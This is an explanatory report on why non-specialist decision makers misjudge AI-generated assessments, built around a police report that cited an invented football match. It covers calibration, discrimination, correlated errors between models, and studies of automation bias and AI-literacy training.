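# Trusting machine-generated assessments: why non-specialists misjudge them and what human review can do

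## What decision makers receive from machines, and what well-placed trust means

A machine-generated assessment is a judgement about facts, causes or prospects that comes wholly or partly from an AI system and goes to someone who must make a decision. It might be a police force's account of the risk at a football match, a list of likely diagnoses, or a note for a minister on a foreign economy. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, write such assessments in fluent prose whether or not they are correct.

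In this report, the reader is the decision maker who receives the assessment but neither produced nor checked it. A reviewer is a person who checks the machine's output before the reader relies on it. Some assessments reach the reader without being reviewed, and the page may not show this.

### One assessment, from model to reader

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police had to advise on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, due in Birmingham on 6 November. Birmingham City Council barred the travelling fans on the advice of a safety advisory group, which acted on a police recommendation, according to the Home Secretary's statement to MPs (Parallel Parliament, 2026). After public criticism, the group planned to reconsider the matter on 24 October. Its chair asked the police for a written report containing information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which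 may be placed on it".

The report cited a 9 November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, writes in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that one police interviewee told inspectors the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search.

The invented match probably did not cause the ban by itself. The group had already advised the ban on 16 October, after an oral briefing that left the match out, and Cooke put much of the blame on confirmation bias within the force. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) attributes a larger role to the machine. The MPs concluded from confidential evidence that some key claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, and that senior officers then repeated them to the advisory group and to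 Parliament.

A language model computes probabilities for its possible answers, which researchers can use to measure its confidence. Users normally see only the wording, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The officer who ran the search saw the wording, knew that a machine had written it, and could have checked a list of fixtures. A reviewer could have done the same. But Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it.

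The advisory group was the last to receive the information, which reached it in a police document. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that even the chief constable told inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI, then acknowledged in a letter to MPs that Copilot had produced the error. If he did not know that AI had been used, the group had little chance of finding out.

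### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The vocabulary for such failures predates language models and comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The standard reference is Lee and See (2004). *Trust in automation* starts from cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

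Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is behaviour, the act of using the output. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs the task. A person's beliefs about a system shape their trust, which shapes their intention to rely on it. Whether they act on that intention also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence.

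An official who doesn't trust her office's summarising tool may still rely on it for a briefing because she has an hour to cover 300 pages and can't read them in time. A colleague may trust the same tool but never use it because the department forbids it. Whether people trust or use the tool doesn't show whether its summaries are accurate.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) found this split between trust and reliance in interviews with eight computer science graduate students. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They distrusted AI but relied on it heavily; one admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." Because the study draws on a few students' accounts of their own habits, it shows that trust and reliance can diverge, but not how often they do.

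Larger experiments suggest that trust and reliance usually move together. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), 80 participants across three task settings rated their trust after each interaction with an AI assistant. At higher levels of trust, they accepted wrong advice more often (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and rejected right advice less often (−0.90 to −0.74). These correlations were calculated across levels of trust, with many interactions pooled at each level, so they probably overstate how well one person's rating predicts that person's next decision.

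Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is on a given task. Lee and See credit the idea to work by Bonnie Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Neville Moray in 1994, but later researchers adopted the form it took in Lee and See's own review. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See also require trust to have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust. Their other requirement is specificity, meaning that trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole.

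Suppose an official receives 1,000 machine judgements a year, of which 900 are right, and she does not know which. Of the 500 about recorded facts, 490 are right, and of the 500 about prospects, 410 are right. If she gives every judgement a 90% chance of being right, her trust matches the overall average but lacks specificity, because it is too low for facts (98% right) and too high for prospects (82%).

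### Calibration and discrimination

Some systems attach a probability to each judgement. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the share of judgements that prove right. Of 200 judgements rated 80% likely, 160 should prove right. If only 120 do, the system is overconfident.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right judgements from wrong ones, case by case, and a well-calibrated system can lack it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme example of a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Such a system has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Similarly, if a tool labels all 1,000 judgements "90% likely" and 900 are right, the labels are accurate but don't help the official find the 100 errors.

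Suppose a better tool marks 800 judgements at 95% and 200 at 70%, and that both marks are accurate. Then 760 of the first group and 140 of the second are right, which again makes 900. But 60 of the 100 errors are now among the 200 judgements marked at 70%, so she knows to check those first.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The better tool's score of about 0.72 is realistic, since Yona and colleagues report values clustering between 0.70 and 0.85 for language models answering factual questions without a search tool. In their simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.71 that withholds its doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% must also withhold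 52% of its right answers.

People who see only a model's text distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones less well than the model's internal probabilities do. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the internal probabilities reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while participants who read the models' explanations reached about 0.59 to 0.60. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, so the size of the gap may differ for newer models.

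The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, captures calibration and discrimination in a single number. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. The score is the average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Here are five invented forecasts:

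| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivers by June | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The ministry approves the budget | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The union accepts the offer | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The court hears the case this year | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| The bridge closes for repairs | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.94, so the score is 0.188. More than two thirds of it comes from one confident mistake about the union. Three of the five events happened, so a forecaster who said 0.6 every time would have matched the overall rate exactly, but would have scored 0.24. Five forecasts are far too few to rank forecasters.

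A small difference in score can also hide a large difference in usefulness. Over the official's 1,000 judgements, the tool that gives every judgement 90% scores 0.090, and the tool with two marks scores 0.080. Only the second tool helps the official find the errors, because it picks out 200 judgements that contain most of them.

### The four outcomes of reliance

An output is right or wrong, and the reader accepts or rejects it. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. The official's year looks quite different under three simple policies:

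| Outcome | Accept everything | Reject 100 at random | Reject the 200 marked 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 900 | 810 | 760 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong, accepted (over-reliance) | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Right, rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 90 | 140 |

Blind acceptance produces the most appropriate outcomes, 900 against 820 for each of the other policies. Rejecting the doubtful 200 is better than blind acceptance only if accepting a wrong judgement does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may not be true of a parking appeal, but it surely is of a cancer diagnosis, where the sensible course is to check the 200 rather than throw them away.

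Studies of reliance have had the same problem with plain counts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, which a participant can raise by always agreeing with a good system. Others counted how often participants agreed with the advice or switched to it, regardless of whether it was right.

A more exact method has participants answer first, see the machine's advice and then answer again. One resulting measure, relative AI reliance, is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the machine was right. The other, relative self-reliance, is how often they keep their answer when they were right at first and the machine was wrong. If the official's first judgement was right in 40 of the 100 cases the machine got wrong, and she stuck to it in 10 of those 40,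 her relative self-reliance is 25%.

These measures work better in laboratory experiments than in offices. An official who opens a finished assessment usually hasn't formed a first judgement of her own, which these measures need for comparison. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, often on tasks outside their experience.

### What studies measure when they report trust

Researchers disagree about whether this research measures trust at all. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way. Experimenters usually vary how reliable the system is, count how often people follow it, and draw conclusions about trust. They would count the official with 300 pages to summarise by seven as trusting the system, even if the official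 followed it only for lack of time. Questionnaires alone don't solve the problem, because Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely appropriately. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about both trust and reliance therefore need to measure each of them.

Benk and Sokol also doubt that trust calibration suits many real decisions. It assumes that someone can establish which outputs were correct, and that the options and goals are settled in advance. Other researchers have tried to define reliance more rigorously in mathematical terms, using known payoffs and an ideal decision maker as the benchmark. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once the decision problem is settled.

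The Birmingham case partly supports them. Anyone could have checked the West Ham match in a minute, but nobody will ever know whether the visiting fans would have caused disorder, because they did not come. The example of the official's 1,000 judgements is closer to the match, because it assumes that the truth eventually comes out. It therefore works best for claims of fact and dated forecasts.

### Two ways to miss an error, and two kinds of checking

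Automation bias is acting on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite other available evidence to the contrary. An official shows this bias if she accepts a machine's assessment even though an embassy cable on her desk contradicts it, or if she approves a suspicious invoice because the screening software raised no alert.

Automation complacency means checking a machine's output less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Here the official is complacent because she never opens the cable. This does no harm in a week without errors, so her results alone will not reveal it. Light checking can be justified. Opening one file in fifty may be enough for a tool that errs once in 10,000 routine cases, but reckless for one that errs once in ten. Experiments have found both failings in trained professionals as well as in novices.

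Checking also takes two forms, which organisations easily confuse. System validation tests whether a system is fit for a stated use, before and during deployment. If the test cases resemble the official's own, validation can supply the figure of 900 in 1,000, which she can use to judge how far to trust the tool in general. In output review, a person checks individual outputs, either all of them or a sample. Even thorough validation of Copilot would have produced only an error rate, and somebody had to look up the match to discover that Maccabi Tel Aviv did not play West Ham on 9 November 2023.

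## Why readers without expertise cannot tell sound judgements from unsound ones

The police officer in Birmingham could have caught the invented match by checking a list of fixtures. Many claims in a machine-generated assessment cannot be checked so easily. Suppose an official reads that a foreign central bank will probably devalue its currency within a year because its usable reserves cover less than three months of imports. She can look up the reserves, but she would need an economist to judge whether the bank could really use them and whether such low cover points to devaluation in a country like this one.

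The argument that she cannot tell whether to believe the assessment has three premises:

1. Judging a claim on its merits takes knowledge of the subject, which the reader lacks.
2. The reader therefore goes by indirect signs, such as how well the text argues or whether another source agrees.
3. In machine-generated text, these signs track correctness poorly.

If all three hold, her confidence will rise and fall from one assessment to the next without following the truth.

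The problem is much older than computers. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form by asking how novices who have no time to become experts can decide which experts to believe.

### What the reader cannot check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot establish whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. The West Ham fixture was exoteric, but the link between reserves and devaluation is esoteric, and expert arguments usually contain many such links. Even a novice who accepts them all may not know how strongly they support the conclusion or which objections another expert would raise.

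A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes two ways a novice might choose between experts who disagree, by assessing the issue or by assessing the experts. It calls assessing the issue "extremely unpromising", because training gives experts an advantage that novices lack by definition.

The philosopher John Hardwig concluded in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Alvin Goldman thinks this goes too far. A patient who doesn't share her doctor's reasons for a diagnosis may still have grounds to think they are good. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

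His novice faces two rivals, like a juror who hears opposing witnesses. An official usually has a single machine-generated assessment and must decide whether to believe it, which makes some of the five less useful to her. If all her 1,000 judgements come from one tool, the tool's credentials and its maker's interests are the same for all of them. These may help her decide how far to trust the tool, but she can't use them to tell the 900 right judgements from the 100 wrong ones. The arguments and the agreement of other sources do vary from one judgement to the next.

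### Fluent arguments and long answers

Novices can sometimes learn from an argument they cannot fully follow. If one expert answers every objection and her rival leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes that as a sign that the first expert knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

Language models produce smooth arguments for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. To test what readers can learn from such prose, Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States through an online panel. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so many answers were wrong, and the models answered only between 50% and 63%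 of the questions correctly.

Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the multiple-choice answers too highly. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with the AUC of about 0.6 already mentioned. Suppose the official has time to check 200 of her 1,000 judgements. If she picks them at random, she will find about 20 of the 100 errors. If she picks the 200 she trusts least, and discriminates as well as these participants did, she will find about 30, assuming that her confidence in right judgements and in wrong ones follows two bell curves of equal width. If she uses the tool that marks its 200 doubtful judgements at 70%, and checks those, she will find 60.

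Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them find errors. In the second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The barest version had about nine words, with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare answer. But their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare answer, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

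The multiple-choice experiments also show that when such readers overruled a machine, they were right less often than it was. Participants saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and in 82% of cases they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. The models scored about 50% overall, so participants tended to overrule them on questions where the models were less accurate than usual. Participants had some sense of when a model was likely to be wrong, but didn't know enough to correct it reliably.

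Among participants who read GPT-3.5's explanations, those who rated their own expertise highly scored only slightly higher than the others (an AUC of 0.600 against 0.579), a difference that could easily be chance. Self-rated knowledge is a poor stand-in for real knowledge, so this doesn't show that specialists would fail too. The researchers also told participants in the short-answer experiments not to look anything up. An official with time to search online should do better than they did, at least on exoteric claims.

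*But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice, however, provides some evidence that lay people can tell sound advice from unsound advice. Participants generally trusted a chatbot's accurate advice and often, though not always, recognised inaccurate advice. Accuracy affected their trust more than any other factor the researchers examined. Tone had little effect, because participants tended to think the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

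The two sets of results are compatible if participants knew more about the subject in one than in the other. Most adults have been ill and have some idea of what a doctor would advise, but few remember much about collisions between carts from school physics. Lack of knowledge is therefore a matter of degree, and the argument is strongest for subjects the reader has no experience of. People who reported low health literacy did trust the chatbot slightly more.

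### Agreement between models

An official who doubts one model can put the same question to another. Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion counts. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two sources that assert it. A source supports the claim to the extent that it is more likely to assert it when the claim is true than when it is false. For two sources together, the support is:

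[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

The first bracket is what *X* contributes, and the second is what *Y* adds. If *X* is a guru and *Y* is a blind follower, *Y* will repeat *X*'s claim whether or not it is true, so the second bracket equals 1 and *Y* adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who repeats the guru only 80% of the time, if he does so equally often for true and false claims. *Y* adds support only if he is less likely to repeat *X*'s claims when they are false than when they are true.

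Suppose the official's 1,000 judgements are all answers to yes-or-no questions, and she puts the questions to a second tool that is also right 900 times. The value of its agreement depends on how many errors the tools have in common:

| | Errors independent | Half the errors in common | All errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools right | 810 | 850 | 900 |
| Both tools wrong | 10 | 50 | 100 |
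| Tools disagree | 180 | 100 | 0 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98.8% | 94.4% | 90% |
| What the second tool adds (second bracket) | 9 | 1.9 | 1 |

A reader who cannot assess a judgement herself may check whether a second tool agrees with it. If the two tools' errors are independent, agreement is very strong evidence that the judgement is right. It is weaker evidence if the tools share errors. Suppose each tool answers the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, and half of each tool's errors are shared. Agreement then raises the chance that an answer is right from 90% to only 94.4%, and both tools give the same wrong answer in 50 cases.

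Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

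Getting a second opinion from another company's model helps less than one would hope. In the same study, two models from one company agreed on errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examines models used to judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of accurate models shared more of their errors than pairs of weak ones. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model becomes less likely to catch the ones that remain.

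Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts many models, just as it attracts many students. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models, including recent ones, on ten benchmarks. They estimated how often two models would fail together by chance, given each model's error rate and how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs whose writing was most alike scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.09 for the pairs whose writing differed most.

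So the excess is modest, and an organisation could roughly halve it by choosing dissimilar models. But the official would still have a problem whenever two models gave the same plausible wrong answer, because she would see them agree on a falsehood, whatever the cause.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. An office without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best, so a vote might still be safer than picking one model blindly. But the office couldn't use the vote to find the right answers that the majority rejected.

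Some researchers get better results from consensus between models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement can be a good guide when the models' errors are not correlated, because wrong answers then vary while correct ones match. Counting votes cannot detect cases where all the models agree on the same wrong answer, and the paper calls the rate of these cases the "shared-error floor".

In the middle column of the table, the first tool is wrong in 50 of the 100 cases where the tools disagree, so the official should have those cases checked first. She can use a second tool to choose what to send to a specialist, as long as she doesn't treat the 900 judgements on which the tools agree as confirmed.

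In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that an opinion can add weight even when it depends on another, and that the formal proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. This argument has some merit for people, since a doctor who defers to a colleague may have chosen that colleague with care, and the choice is then some evidence of the colleague's skill. When two models with similar training data agree, neither has chosen the other for its competence, so Coady's argument gives the official little reason to put extra weight on their agreement.

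### Credentials and vested interests

A medical degree reassures a patient because other doctors examined the graduate. Benchmark scores and passed professional exams are credentials of a kind for language models. Examiners can assume that a person who answers hard questions will manage easier ones, but this assumption does not hold for language models. A model can outperform people on tasks they find hard and fail at tasks they find easy, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier".

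An exam also tests the model alone, without the person who will use it. To measure how much difference that makes, Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten. Each person had to identify a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

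When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Some of that loss occurred because participants left out symptoms needed for the diagnosis, rather than because they judged the model's answers poorly. But the models also mentioned relevant conditions that participants then left out of their own answers, as one would expect if they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad. The participants worked from written scenarios rather than their own symptoms, and the models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions. Even so, a hospital manager who reads that a chatbot scores 95% on diagnosis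 would be badly wrong to expect patients who use it to do as well.

The problem of shared errors returns when another AI system does the assessing. Kim and colleagues used accurate models to grade the other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked an answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They also underrated more accurate models.

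Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies that sell AI systems have similar reasons to publish flattering results, so a buyer should discount their figures. But the official can't use this to assess the judgement about the central bank, because the vendor gains no more from a wrong forecast than from a right one.

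Training may also bias the answers. Developers train models partly on people's choices between rival answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize that this could make explanations more convincing than they should be. If so, training strengthens the features that readers use to judge the text.

### Track records

Goldman considers track records perhaps the novice's best evidence. They work because anyone can eventually check some claims that only experts could assess at first. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given date a century from now, but on that date anyone there can check. Likewise, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Someone who keeps being right in this way must know something that others don't.

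A tester can build a track record faster for an AI system than for a human expert, because a model can answer thousands of questions in a day and no person would sit through that many. But the record covers only one version of the system on one kind of task, and the vendor may replace that version before the results are in. Some judgements, like the one about the banned fans in Birmingham, can never be checked against an outcome.

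Knowing exactly how often a tool is right does not help a reader pick out its errors. If the official knows only that her tool is right 900 times in 1,000, she is no better placed than with the tool that labels every judgement 90% likely. Her trust is calibrated, but she can tell right judgements from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). To find 90 of the 100 errors, she would have to check about 900 of the 1,000 judgements.

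She can do better with a record of how often the tool is right on each kind of judgement. In her earlier figures, it was right on 490 of 500 judgements about recorded facts and on 410 of 500 about prospects. If she learns this, her AUC rises to about 0.72, matching that of the tool with two confidence marks, and she knows that 90 of the 100 errors are among the prospects. She doesn't need to understand the arguments about reserves or exchange rates, but someone has to sort the judgements by kind and find out which were right.

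### Whether people learn from outcomes

One objection to this argument is that readers use a tool for months, see some of its advice succeed and some fail, and could learn where it is reliable, much as drivers learn which junctions their satellite navigation gets wrong. *Learning to Trust* (2026) explains why this matters for design. If people learn to correct for a system's misleading confidence scores, designers can tolerate scores that are somewhat off. Otherwise, they must fix the scores, which may make the system less accurate or less fair.

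*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how well people learn an AI system's accuracy when it does several jobs. The 240 participants completed a total of 7,200 trials, which involved checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's outputs to fix its accuracy on each task. They then compared participants' beliefs about that accuracy with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

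Participants learned, but at roughly half the ideal rate. For example, an official might begin with 70% trust in a tool and hold that belief as firmly as if she had already seen seven successes and three failures. She then sees ten more outputs, of which four are right. That makes 11 successes out of 20, so by Bayes' rule her trust should fall to 55%. At half the ideal rate, it would fall only to 62.5%.

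Slow learning isn't always a fault, because it protects people from abandoning a good tool after one bad day, and with enough feedback they would still arrive at the right figure. A more awkward finding from the same experiment is that participants carried some of their belief in the AI over to the next task. Each additional 10 points of belief at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher on the next.

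It is sensible to carry some trust over from one task to another, since a system that does well at one task may be well made in general. The researchers argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task, because accuracy can differ so much between tasks, but that seems too strict. Still, an official whose tool corrects her grammar flawlessly every morning has very little evidence about the accuracy of its currency forecasts. If she behaves like these participants, she will trust the forecasts more anyway. That trust is likely to affect whether she accepts them, because participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main predictor of whether they accepted its output.

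Watching a system at work does not necessarily teach people where it will fail, either. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who see an AI perform one task often can't predict any better how it will do on a different one. People could in principle learn a consistent pattern of errors, but they have few rules to go by when errors vary irregularly from task to task.

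Participants in experiments of this kind also get a lot of feedback. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), for instance, they found out on every trial whether the AI had been correct, right after deciding whether to rely on it. An official who reads a forecast of devaluation within a year may wait a year for the answer. By then she may have a new post, or the ministry may be using a new model. If she acted on the forecast by moving money out of the country, and other governments did the same, the outcome won't be a clean test of whether the machine was right.

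## What training in AI changes and what it leaves unchanged

Employers can try to teach officials about a tool's weaknesses if the officials learn little about them by using it. The original 2024 wording of Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Whether training helps depends on what it teaches and on why people trusted the wrong assessments.

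### How models work, the subject, and statistics

An AI course may teach how models work, how to judge their output in a particular field, or how to reason about numbers, and each of these helps with different mistakes.

Someone who understands how language models work knows that they can invent a precise-looking reference and that they tend to give generic answers to questions with missing details. She will look up names, dates and sources, and would probably have looked up the West Ham match. But she can't use this knowledge to judge whether low reserves point to a devaluation.

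An economist could spot a bad argument about reserves without knowing anything about AI. He may know, for example, that the central bank has already pledged half of them as collateral. He could still miss an invented figure if it looked plausible and he didn't check the source.

Statistics helps with errors that neither of them may notice. Suppose the assessment says that reserves covered less than three months of imports before nine of the last twelve devaluations. A reader might conclude that a country with such low reserves has a 75% chance of devaluing. To work out the real chance, she also needs to know how often reserves were low and nothing happened. Here are invented figures for 200 cases, each of them one country in one year:

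| Reserves | Devaluation within a year | No devaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under three months of imports | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Three months or more | 3 | 137 | 140 |

Of the 60 countries with low reserves, 9 (15%) devalued. That is about seven times the 2% rate among the other countries, but it doesn't make a devaluation probable. A reader with some statistics would notice that the assessment had left out the 51 countries that had low reserves and didn't devalue. She would still need an economist to tell her whether this country resembles those 60.

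### Experience of AI and willingness to follow it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how general experience of AI affects how much people rely on it. Their survey experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

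Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, using two quiz questions and measures of how much the person had heard about and used AI. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate how much they know. In their view, complete novices distrust AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and the most experienced rely on it about as much as they should.

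These figures don't establish the last part of that account. A changed answer counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so the most experienced participants may have rejected more good advice as well as more bad. Very few of them were real experts, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The survey also compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how a course would affect a novice.

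A follow-up did separate the results for right and wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture, they switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1%).

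The second comparison is hard to interpret. Its number of trials equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the "rejections" probably include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues think that military and AI training may explain why the cadets made fewer mistakes, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. When the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background and several other differences, the cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice (they followed it in 8.3% of the trials where the advice was wrong, the civilians in 18.2%). But AI background itself did not predict who followed wrong advice. That analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship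 and could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey. Still, it gives little reason to credit the cadets' knowledge of AI rather than, say, their motivation or the rest of their training. The two groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets three years later.

### Doctors who had taken a course

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers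 had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Other doctors, who didn't know which group a participant belonged to, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed ones 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

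These averages probably understate the effect of a flawed recommendation. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap in the affected cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all.

The trial shows that a model's mistakes can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of AI training. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

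Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that any wrong information would produce the same effect. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken note will also make a worse diagnosis, and nobody would call that a bias towards machines. The trial cannot rule this out, because none of the doctors received bad advice from another source.

Another control group could show whether doctors give advice extra weight because it comes from an AI system. These doctors would have the same training and receive the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but would believe that they came from a senior colleague. If their scores fell just as far, the AI source would have made no difference. If they fell less, the difference would measure that extra weight. A group with no advice would also help. Good recommendations presumably raised the first group's scores, so the present gap combines the harm from bad advice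 with the loss of good advice. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would need to run the whole trial with untrained doctors too.

The aircraft experiments included this comparison, and it mostly supports the reply. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained, the 9,000 participants changed their answers more often if the advice came from a human analyst than if it came from an AI. When the adviser was described as still in training, they changed their answers more often for the AI. Among the cadets and the young civilians, the source of the advice made no significant difference. Doctors might behave differently, though, because diagnosing a patient is very unlike identifying an aircraft in ten seconds.

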